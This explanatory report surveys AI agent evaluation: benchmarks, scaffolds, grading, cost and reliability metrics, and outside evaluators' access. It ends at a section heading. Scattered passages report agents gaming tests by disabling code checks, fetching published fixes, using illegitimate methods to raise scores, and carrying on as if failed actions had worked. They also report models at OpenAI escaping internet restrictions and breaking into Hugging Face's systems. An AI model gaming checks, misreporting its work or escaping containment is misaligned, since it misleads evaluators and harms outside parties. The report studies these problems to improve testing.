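# The Princeton-led report of October 2026 on trends in AI agent evaluation

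## What an AI agent evaluation consists of

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it takes actions toward a goal over many steps. A language model alone responds to text with text, once, and keeps no memory of the exchange. When software lets the model run commands, open files or browse websites, and repeatedly feeds the results back to it, the model can repair a program or book a flight. An AI agent evaluation tests how well an agent does this kind of work, usually by giving it tasks and scoring the results. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers adjust their training in response to the scores, customers use them to choose products, and investors and regulators act on them.

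Specialists do not agree on where a chatbot ends and an agent begins. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) recaps a workshop of more than 40 experts at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. It reports that some definitions depend on tool use and others on planning or continual learning, and it suggests treating agency as a matter of degree. That is probably good enough for testing, because the practical difference from a chatbot is easy to see.

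To test a chatbot, an examiner sends a question and compares the answer with a key. Unlike a chatbot, an agent changes things outside the conversation as it works, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it, and what it writes at the end may not match what it did. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight. The test checks whether the reservation exists in the database. There is also rarely only one right way to complete a task. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in one benchmark because it found a loophole in the booking policy that got the customer a better result than the test's designers had planned for.

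### One task from start to finish

Suppose an open-source calendar program has a bug that makes events repeating on the 31st of each month disappear in shorter months. A tester turns this bug into a task in a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Separate software, called the evaluation harness, sets up the task, starts the agent and records what happens. Each attempt by an agent at a task is called a run.

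The run begins with the instruction, here a two-line bug report and a request to fix the bug. The bug report may leave out behaviour that the scoring checks for. This happened in SWE-bench Verified, a real benchmark whose 500 tasks come from bug reports in open-source Python projects. One task describes a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests check for three. OpenAI found in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that models often fixed the described fault and still failed the task.

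The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, making it an agent. It sends the model the bug report and a list of available tools, carries out the model's tool requests, and in many products shortens the conversation when it grows too long. Many engineers also call this layer a harness, and the confusion prompted a Hugging Face glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). The effects of a scaffold can be mistaken for a weakness of the model. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran one Qwen model in three coding scaffolds, and it scored 8 to 9 percentage points lower in OpenCode than in the other two. The lower score was associated with replies that hit a length limit, which OpenCode does not continue.

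The agent works in an environment. For the calendar bug, this is a sealed-off computer holding the program's code as it was before anyone fixed the bug. The tester decides how much time, memory and processing power the agent gets, and an agent that was close to finishing can fail because a limit was too tight. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical tasks at a computer's command line, recalibrated these limits for version 4.0. They now allow eight hours for every task, and frontier models rarely or never run out of time.

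Inside the environment, the model works through tool calls. It writes a request to search the code for the word "monthly", and the scaffold runs the search and returns the matching lines. The model then requests one of the files, rewrites the line that skips impossible dates, and runs the program to check whether April now has its event. A real repair might take dozens of such exchanges. But if a tool can reach the internet, the agent may be able to skip this work, because the original fix for an open-source bug is usually public. When Liu and Han left web access on in early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut the connection.

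When the agent stops, it is scored on the final state, meaning the calendar program's files as the agent left them. Its closing message, which will probably claim success, doesn't affect the score. Files can still pass for the wrong reason. Hamin and Edelman, writing in late 2025 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, found runs in which a model had disabled checks in the code to make the tests pass.

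The grader turns the final state into a score. For a bug like this one, it runs two groups of tests that the agent never saw. One group fails on the old code and should pass on repaired code, while the other checks that everything else still works. The agent has to pass them all. Where no such tests exist, a language model with a list of criteria or a human expert grades the result. Tests written for one particular fix tend to reject other fixes that work equally well. OpenAI had engineers review 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of those tasks. One task's tests required a function name that the bug report never mentioned. Because the review covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with, the rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, but the engineers still found serious faults in roughly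 80 of its 500 tasks. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the successor's tasks were broken too.

The run produces a log, the full record of the model's outputs, its tool calls and their results. Anthropic's engineers do not take a score at face value until someone has read some of the logs. Each log covers only one attempt, though, and the next may end differently. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. The score from a single pass through the tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which pass they picked. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, varied the model, the time limit, the instructions and other settings on four tasks from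 astrophysics and genomics. About 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between runs with the same settings, more than from all their changes combined.

### What is under test, and what the score is for

A pass on the calendar run could reflect the model alone or the model with its scaffold, and published scores often don't separate the two. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the scaffold often matters more than the model on long tasks when the models are of similar strength. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product, than in a standardised scaffold (55.4% against 45.9%). The six leading models were all within 4.9 points of one another in the standardised scaffold.

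Liu and Han found less evidence that the scaffold matters after adding a control that earlier comparisons lacked, which was to rerun the same model in the same scaffold. Across seven models on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a median of 13% of tasks changed outcome when the scaffold was swapped, the same as when the model was rerun in the same scaffold. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and the minimal scaffold mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points over four models.

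These findings conflict less than they seem to. Liu and Han compared three finished products, mostly on one kind of work. The largest gaps that Zhang and colleagues cite come from less evenly matched scaffolds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a scaffold for software repair and 34% in a general-purpose one, a much larger difference than reruns normally produce. The scaffold's effect on rankings also depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how consistently the same models rank across different scaffolds, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Its estimates range from 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, although the low estimate has wide uncertainty. Anyone ranking models should therefore test each one in several scaffolds, while someone buying a finished agent can treat the scaffold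 as part of the product. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes benchmark results, reports Terminal-Bench scores only for named combinations of model and agent software.

People also use the same score to support different claims. A legitimate pass on the calendar bug is decent evidence that the agent can fix this sort of bug (capability), but weak evidence that it will do so consistently and predictably (reliability). An agent that succeeds three times out of four will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time, which matters to anyone who plans to let it edit the program unattended.

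Safety claims require different tasks, such as ones that test whether an agent could break into a server or whether it respects a restriction that stands in its way. For these claims, underestimating an agent's ability can also be worse than overestimating it. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, then 95% after an Anthropic researcher found faults in the grading and the tasks, and the team fixed them and switched to a less restrictive scaffold. The first score only made the model look like a worse research assistant, but if the benchmark had measured skill at cyberattacks, the same faults would have made a dangerous model look harmless.

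Test results reveal even less about whether a company's practices are sound. However many tasks an agent completes, its results can't establish whether the developer monitors the agents its own staff use, or whether anyone reads the alerts. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the risks from the most advanced models depend on how developers use and govern them internally, and that tests from outside give little view of this.

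### Who does the testing, and what they can see

Developers test their own agents and have access to the most information, including unreleased models, user data and the results of attacks staged by their own staff. They also have a commercial interest in good results, although OpenAI published the damaging audits of both SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped to create, and SWE-Bench Pro.

Anyone else who tests an AI system and is not controlled by its developer is a third-party evaluator. Academic groups design benchmarks and study testing methods, often through an API, a public interface that lets a program send text to a model and get text back. Liu and Han used APIs for five of their seven models and ran the other two on local machines, which is possible when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit,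 tests what agents can do and how they misbehave, and Scale AI tests models commercially. According to NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, both caught models using illegitimate methods to raise their scores. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, scores fell by about 15%. Dave and colleagues point out that evaluators may have a conflict of interest if they take payment from the companies they test or sell them other services.

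The developer largely decides how much an evaluator can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls sending inputs and reading outputs black-box access. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning, and white-box access includes the weights and internal activity. Access to source code, training data and internal test results is a separate category, called outside-the-box access. Outsiders often get only black-box access, which can support a claim about capability and, with enough runs, about reliability.

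Charnock and colleagues note that third parties have tested pre-release versions of models, and sometimes variants without the usual safeguards, but mostly still through an API. Governments have negotiated similar arrangements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* names Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as new partners for pre-release tests. Earlier partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continue on renegotiated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily judge how demanding this testing is. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for it in August 2026 but had still not released the text in September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

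Access to internal systems is rarer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes graded levels of access, the third of which includes a developer's full internal test reports and logs. It describes the second level as clearly feasible for companies already. In March 2026, METR assessed Anthropic's internal systems with employee-like access, the first such assessment of a frontier developer.

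Long-running agents made the subject urgent in 2026. Tabassi and colleagues observe that most existing benchmarks cover minutes or hours of work, while agents in use may run for longer, relying on what they gathered in earlier steps and compounding their errors. Developers have also begun to hand parts of their own research to their most capable agents, and outside testers have mostly been unable to observe this work. During internal testing at OpenAI, models got around restrictions on internet access and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Charnock and colleagues treat this incident as the clearest sign of the gap in outside testing. Even a thorough test through an API would have shown little about the containment that failed. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating, and the scale of the incident forced them to delegate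 much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to letting independent evaluators work inside their companies.

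## The report and the group behind it

Twelve researchers published *Emerging Trends in AI Agent Evaluation* in October 2026. The report covers the growing calls for independent and embedded evaluation, in which outsiders get employee-like access to an AI company, and how a growing number of evaluators could coordinate. Felix Chen is the first author, and the last two are the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. The others are Rishi Bommasani, Magda Dubois, Peter Kirgis, Sanmi Koyejo, Nitya Nadgir, Stephan Rabanser, Anka Reuel, Elham Tabassi and Cozmin Ududec.

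Little else about the report can be confirmed. Kapoor's publication list at Princeton University classes it as a preprint, a paper released before formal publication. The list links to a project page but has no summary, so it doesn't show which trends the authors identify, what evidence they offer or whom they advise. No published response had been found by early December 2026. The authors' earlier work helps explain their interest in the subject, but it doesn't show what this report found.

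### From better benchmarks to open-ended tests

Kapoor, Narayanan, Nadgir and two Princeton colleagues published *AI Agents That Matter* in 2024. They summarised their main complaint in *New paper*, a post in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Testing practices at the time, they wrote, encouraged agents that did well on benchmarks without being useful. A developer who gets credit only for a score has reason to tune an agent to the benchmark, whether or not the changes help with real work. Kapoor adds in his research statement, *Developing rigorous AI evaluation for trustworthy science and policy*, that benchmarks reward shortcuts over genuine capabilities. Agents have improved enormously since 2024, but the problem remains. The models that fetched published bug fixes in Liu and Han's early runs were taking this kind of shortcut.

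The group at first tried to build better benchmarks. CORE-Bench, from September 2024, has 270 tasks based on 90 scientific papers in computer science, social science and medicine. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) introduced a shared evaluation harness for nine benchmarks, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* followed in 2026. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* and *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* both appeared in May 2026. The second paper is about long, messy tasks, which the group now runs through a project called CRUX, and seven of the October report's authors worked on it. The 2024 complaint was mostly that benchmarks overstate agents' abilities, but in this paper Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue that benchmarks can also understate what agents are able to do in practice.

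Kapoor, one of the report's authors, had also campaigned for outside testing before the report. He co-wrote *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), which called for AI companies to protect researchers who probe their systems in good faith. More than 350 people signed an accompanying open letter. In 2025 he co-wrote another paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*.

Much of the work on agents comes from SAgE (Science of Agent Evaluation), a Princeton research group that includes Kirgis and Rabanser. SAgE discloses funding from the philanthropic organisations Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, and from Princeton's AI Lab, Catalysis Initiative, and Language and Intelligence Initiative. OpenAI and Google have also given it API credits to run their models in tests. Such credits matter to an academic group, since the 21,730 runs behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard paper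 cost about $40,000. The credits make SAgE somewhat dependent on two companies whose models it tests, though probably less than if those companies paid its salaries.

### STABL and the authors' outlook on AI

On 10 November 2026 three of the report's authors launched a non-profit research organisation, STABL (Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe advanced AI as a transformative technology whose effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast capabilities improve. They see existing institutions as a source of stability but think they need serious reform. They also want a broad set of defences against AI risks. Alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue their developers' intended goals, is only one of these, and they consider society's resilience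 to harm the most neglected.

This outlook builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They counted even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal", and objected to treating AI as something like a separate species.

In the launch post, the founders place themselves between two camps. One expects superintelligence to overcome every practical obstacle, a view they attribute to many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics. The other treats existing professions and rules as fixed and wants technology to fit around them. The founders illustrate how they differ from both with an example from medicine. If someone predicts that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, a sceptic can reply that clinical trials take years. The founders accept this but also ask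 whether drug testing could be made faster.

Their outlook also affects what they choose to test. Many forecasts of explosive progress rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but they think most attempts to measure it use tasks where success is easy to verify. They see a widening gap between performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones, so they plan to test regularly, through CRUX, whether agents can do open-ended AI research.

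The founders acknowledge that their worldview shapes both the questions they ask and how they try to answer them. This could bias their work, separately from any effect of funding, because researchers who expect bottlenecks may pick the tasks most likely to reveal them. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models and scaffolds, which is a partial safeguard. It would be a stronger one if they fixed the grading standard in advance, so that they could not make it stricter as agents improved.

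## How agents are scored for accuracy, cost and reliability

In 2025, published scores were a poor basis for comparing agents because evaluators rarely reported the cost of their runs or tested the same model in different scaffolds. Narayanan, Kapoor and their co-authors chose nine benchmarks and nine models and looked for earlier results. They found only two benchmarks on which four or more of these models had been tested in the same scaffold. With the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, released that October, they tried to fill in the missing results under equal conditions.

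### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

To enter an agent, a researcher only has to wrap its scaffold in one short Python function that receives a task and returns an answer. The team converted the nine benchmarks to a common format that holds the task data and the scoring procedure. Setting up a single benchmark, which could previously take someone a week, then took hours.

One command then starts the evaluation. The harness spreads the tasks over hundreds of rented virtual machines, so runs that would take weeks one after another finish in hours. It keeps the agent's software separate from the benchmark's because the two often need different versions of the same programs. It also logs every call to the model and counts the tokens, which are the word fragments that models read and write and that developers charge for. After each run, the benchmark's own procedure scores the results, and the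 accuracy and cost go onto a public leaderboard.

Some differences remain even in a shared harness. The team found that some providers replaced a model without notice while keeping its name. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, could supply differently compressed copies of a model under one name. Timings were also unreliable because everything ran in parallel and providers limit how fast a customer can send requests, so the leaderboard doesn't rank agents by speed.

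The 21,730 runs in the original paper covered web browsing, programming, scientific research and customer service. Readers can compare models within one scaffold, or scaffolds for one model, and check whether the result holds on another benchmark, which it often doesn't. On Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct, so a ranking from either scaffold alone would have favoured one company. Scaffolds built for a particular benchmark usually beat the team's general-purpose one, in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on a shortened SWE-bench Verified, but the general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24.

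Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model writes to itself before it acts. According to the paper's abstract, higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, but the results section supports a weaker claim, that accuracy was equal or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons. For Anthropic's models, "high" effort meant only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, which is not much for a long task.

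These results are now mostly of historical interest. The leaderboard's website, Princeton University's *HAL*, lists 26,597 runs, but the group has paused adding new models while it works on reliability. The newest models listed are from Claude's 4.5 generation, and even these changed the earlier rankings. On GAIA, a test of general research tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 74.5% for $178, while the older Claude Opus 4.1 scored 68.5% for $562. The site also explains how Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95%. The model scored 77.8% with the Claude Code scaffold and automatic grading, and grading by hand accounted for the rest of the increase. The group then declared the benchmark solved.

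### Comparing accuracy and cost together

Suppose three agents attempt the same set of tasks. Agent A solves 60% of them at $1 a task, B solves 62% at $5, and C solves 58% at $2. Nobody should choose C, because A solves more tasks for less money, or "dominates" C in the usual terminology.

Choosing between A and B is harder. Over 100 tasks, B costs $400 more than A and solves two more tasks, so each extra success costs $200. That is worth paying if each failure takes up a day of a lawyer's time, but not if someone can fix it in five minutes. Either choice is defensible, and A and B make up the Pareto frontier, the set of agents that no other agent dominates.

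Dividing score by cost can rank agents misleadingly. A gets 60 points per dollar, C gets 29 and B gets 12.4, which puts C ahead of B even though A is both more accurate and cheaper than C. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends plotting the whole frontier first and then applying the buyer's own limits, such as a minimum accuracy or a maximum price. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard also accounts for mixtures of agents. Sending half the tasks to A and half to B would solve 61% of them at an average of $3, so a fourth agent that solved 60.5% at $3 would be off the leaderboard's frontier, even though neither A nor B alone beats it on both accuracy and cost.

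Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues had already argued for this kind of comparison in *AI Agents That Matter*, as *DeltaSelect* (2026), a paper on cheaper testing of coding agents, acknowledges. One of their reasons was that repeated attempts can distort a ranking. An agent that tries each task five times and keeps the best answer will tend to beat one that tries once, so a table showing only accuracy makes a bigger budget look like a better design. Higher spending doesn't always bring higher accuracy, though. In the leaderboard's results for SciCode, a test of scientific programming, o3 with tools and o4-mini in a scaffold called Zero Shot both scored 9.2%, but the first cost $111 and the second $1.74.

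In the 2025 results, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier of a typical benchmark. The most expensive model was on it for only one of the nine benchmarks, while the cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it for seven. Frontiers based on dollar costs quickly go out of date because prices change. OpenAI, for example, cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release. When Narayanan and colleagues counted tokens instead of dollars, Claude Opus 4.1 reached the frontier on three of eight benchmarks instead of one.

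With newer models, paying more adds even less accuracy. In November, *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar et al., 2026) tested 12 models in five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from a folder of conflicting emails and listings. The tasks were derived from more than 10 million real requests to AI assistants. Each agent attempted each task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, for 53,100 runs in all. GPT-6 Astra had the highest accuracy, 62.5%, at an estimated $1.10 per attempt. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 61.9% at $0.83, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 61.4% at $0.19. All three are on the cost-accuracy frontier, but at those rates 100 attempts with Astra cost $91 more than 100 with Sol and yield about one more success. In the OpenClaw scaffold, Sol dominates Astra, scoring 63.0% against 62.4% at about a sixth of the price.

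Changing the scaffold affected cost more than accuracy. Average scores ranged only from 42.9% in Claude Code to 45.2% in OpenClaw, while the average cost per run ranged from $0.29 in Pi to $0.53 in OpenClaw. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for professional work, cites another comparison with the same pattern. Koc works for the foundation behind OpenClaw, and several co-authors maintain OpenClaw, but it led Pi by only a hundredth of a point, so the conflict of interest hardly matters for the ranking.

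ShellBench also provides evidence on whether scaffolds matter a great deal, as Zhang and colleagues think, or have little effect, as Liu and Han found. Across 11 models of very different strength, the choice of model accounted for 95.7% of the variation in scores and the choice of scaffold for 0.4%. Among the five strongest models, the scaffold's share rose to 16.5%. Some pairings performed badly, such as GPT-6.1 Sol in Claude Code, which scored 8.2 points below Sol's average.

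### How much compute an agent may use

Every test also sets a limit, explicitly or implicitly, on how many tokens an agent may use. *More compute, more capability*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, measured the effect of raising that limit. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens per task raised performance by about 25% on software engineering benchmarks. About 8% of the institute's own cybersecurity tasks were solved only when the limit was 10 million tokens or more. Models needed at least 30 million tokens to complete a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

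The tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. This distorts time horizons, which measure the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete with a given chance of success. AISI estimated that the best models could complete cybersecurity tasks of about 2 hours with an 80% chance of success when given 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of about 14 hours when given 50 million. Newer models also made better use of large budgets than older ones did. The trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget, so forecasters who rely on small-budget tests would underestimate the pace of progress.

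More compute doesn't help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps when agents can check their own work, for instance by running a program. Wiedmann and colleagues gave agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes on astrophysics and genomics tasks, and found that the benefit of extra time also depended on model size. With more time, the small and medium-sized models finished more often but with worse results, while the largest model improved on both counts. Telling agents how to load and use the right scientific software raised scores more than extra time or a larger model did, and it made the runs cheaper.

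Raising reasoning effort now appears to help more often than it did in 2025. In ShellBench, 11 of 12 models scored higher at their highest setting than at their lowest. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 19.1 points and the three leading models gained 2.9 to 4.2, while Gemini 4 Carbon was the only model to get worse, losing 4.1. Newer models are probably better at using the extra reasoning, but the tests also differ. ShellBench uses different tasks and averages each model's results over several scaffolds, so its results are less affected by chance than the 36 separate comparisons of 2025.

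A token limit that matches a buyer's own budget is sensible for choosing an agent, but it is a bad basis for claims about danger, because an attacker may be willing to use more tokens than the tester did. AISI recommends reporting a curve of scores against compute and treating the last point as a lower bound if the curve is still rising.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A tester can also spend compute on several separate attempts at the same task. There are then two quite different ways to count success. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

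pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With p = 0.7 and three attempts, pass@3 is 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%, and pass^3 is 0.7³, or 34.3%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run the tests on three proposed repairs and keep one that works. Pass^k matters more to a company that lets an agent issue refunds unattended, because the company can't undo bad attempts.

These figures assume that the agent has the same 70% chance on every task. A different agent might always succeed on 70% of tasks and always fail on the other 30%. Its average, pass@3 and pass^3 would all be 70%, because repeating a task would never change the outcome. This agent would be much easier to work with, since its user could learn which tasks not to give it. Both agents have the same average score, so the average can't show how reliable either of them is.

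Real agents fall in between. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of single attempts in ShellBench. If it had had the same chance of passing every task, its pass@3 would have been 94.7% and its pass^3 24.4%. The actual figures were 75.1% and 48.8%, so Astra passed all three attempts on about 49% of tasks, failed all three on about 25%, and had mixed results on the remaining 26%.

Part of that 26% may come from the grading. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, graded 90 of the 100 tasks. When Koc and colleagues had 40 unchanged pieces of work graded repeatedly, 6 received both a pass and a fail, so an agent's results could vary even when its work didn't. The grading was also all-or-nothing. On the restaurant task, agents chose the right venue in 522 of 531 attempts but passed only 152, mostly because they didn't name the files they had relied on.

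### The Princeton reliability paper

Pass^k measures only one part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures are dangerous to define twelve metrics across four dimensions of reliability. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
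|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcomes; mix of actions; order of actions; use of time, money and other resources |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Accuracy with tool faults, with altered data formats and with reworded instructions, each as a share of normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Does it know when it is likely to fail? | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
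| Safety | How much damage do its failures do? | Share of tasks without a violation; severity of the violations |

Outcome consistency is the measure most similar to pass^k. For each task, it equals (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of attempts that succeeded. It is 1 if all attempts succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly.

Predictability concerns the confidence an agent states after finishing a task. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it claims 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. An agent that claims 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is well calibrated but scores badly on discrimination, because its stated confidence doesn't help the user decide which results to check. The Brier score, which combines both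 qualities, is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome on each task.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1% would still have a good average.

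The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA and on 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's help desk. The full airline set has 50 tasks, but earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The team then repeated the tasks with five rewordings of the instructions, with changed data formats, and with faults, such as failed API calls, injected at a rate of 20%.

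The main finding is that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy climbed. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Most agents coped well with faults and changed formats, but many still did worse when a request was reworded. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. Agents tended to choose similar actions on each attempt but in a different order, and the tokens and computing time they used varied widely. Safety violations became rarer, and the most common were incorrect charges and refunds.

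The paper's first version, from February 2026, covered 14 models, according to the team's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the corrections made since then. Four readers pointed out a mistake in the formula for outcome consistency, which gave every task with mixed results a score of zero. An agent that succeeds at a task four times out of five now gets 0.36 instead of 0. The team also blocked three ways for agents to find GAIA's answers, and added newer models. The general finding still held, as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

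### Does reliability really lag behind accuracy?

The overall reliability score is a poor way to answer this. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The two scales aren't comparable, though, because some parts of the reliability score start high. Even the least robust agent scores 0.84 for robustness, which leaves little room for improvement, so the overall score would rise slowly however good the agents became.

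Rabanser and colleagues describe their reliability metrics as independent of raw accuracy, but the Brier score, which they use to measure predictability, depends on it. An agent that claimed 90% confidence on every task would score 0.32 with an accuracy of 16.7% and 0.79 with an accuracy of 74.6%, even though it would be no better at judging when it might fail. Those are the accuracies of the agents with the lowest and highest overall reliability, whose actual Brier scores are 0.43 and 0.84. Predictability accounts for more than three quarters of the reliability gap between these two agents, so much of the apparent progress in reliability may be progress in accuracy that has been counted twice.

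Outcome consistency is easier to interpret, but it also depends on accuracy. The tracker's weakest agent, with 16.7% accuracy, scores 0.80, presumably because it keeps failing the same tasks. An agent with 50.3% accuracy has the lowest consistency, 0.55, and the four agents above 74% accuracy all score between 0.81 and 0.87. An agent that improves from very poor to middling accuracy therefore tends to become less consistent, and it has to become more consistent again if it approaches perfect accuracy. This relationship explains some of the lag in reliability, but not all of it, because the newest models gained accuracy on GAIA without becoming more reliable.

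Later benchmarks show the same problem in newer models, although none of them tracks it over time as the Princeton paper does. In ShellBench, all combinations of model and scaffold averaged 44.4% on single attempts, 61.2% on pass@3 and 28.2% on pass^3. Applied to these results, the Princeton formula gives an outcome consistency of about 0.71 for the average combination and 0.77 for GPT-6 Astra. Astra therefore leads the average by 18 points in accuracy but has a fairly small advantage in consistency.

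*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that reliability should be measured separately. The researchers gave models 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. Software then checked the company's records for wrong, missing or extra changes. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts and on 47.5% of tasks all 20 times. Kimi-K3 was 9 points behind on single attempts, at 57.4%, but succeeded all 20 times on 17.6% of tasks. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of tasks at least once and 10.9% every time. A language model played the customer, and its replies could vary, so not all of the inconsistency comes from the agents. But this applies to every model tested and is unlikely to explain such large differences between them.

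Opus 5's result is also fairly encouraging. If it had a 66.5% chance on every task, it would almost never succeed 20 times in a row, so it must be dependable on a large group of tasks. Wiedmann and colleagues likewise found that agent configurations with higher scores varied less from run to run. Accuracy and consistency tend to improve together once accuracy is high, but the average score doesn't show how much consistency has improved.

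The finding that agents cope well with faults looks less certain. Li and colleagues traced about 80% of failures, averaged across models, to agents that didn't recover from tool errors, unmet preconditions or unsuccessful searches, sometimes carrying on as if the action had worked. The share was 97% for GPT-6 Astra. The two results are compatible because an agent can get past many injected faults by retrying, but retrying doesn't help when a booking can't legally be changed. The Princeton test probably covered the easier kind of fault.

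How much reliability matters depends on who checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for a person. Of the ShellBench attempts that met every requirement for correctness, 9.9% still broke a safety requirement, for example by disclosing a private calendar entry. Gemini 4 Carbon came fourth in accuracy but failed a safety requirement in 20.6% of runs, more than twice as often as Astra. Some of these failures are incomplete answers, since several of the safety requirements also fail an agent that leaves something out. Others would cost money, such as the duplicate or incorrect payments that agents recommended in 214 of 531 attempts at a task about freight bills.

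## What the logs show that scores hide

A pass or fail shows how a run ended, but not how the agent got there. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Peter Kirgis, Kapoor, Narayanan and eight colleagues argue that a benchmark score isn't credible until someone has studied its logs. The authors come from Princeton, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the research organisations Apollo Research and Transluce, and elsewhere. They read hundreds of public logs, compared their findings with reports from organisations that test frontier models, and sorted the problems into three threats to a score's credibility.

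### Three threats to a score's credibility

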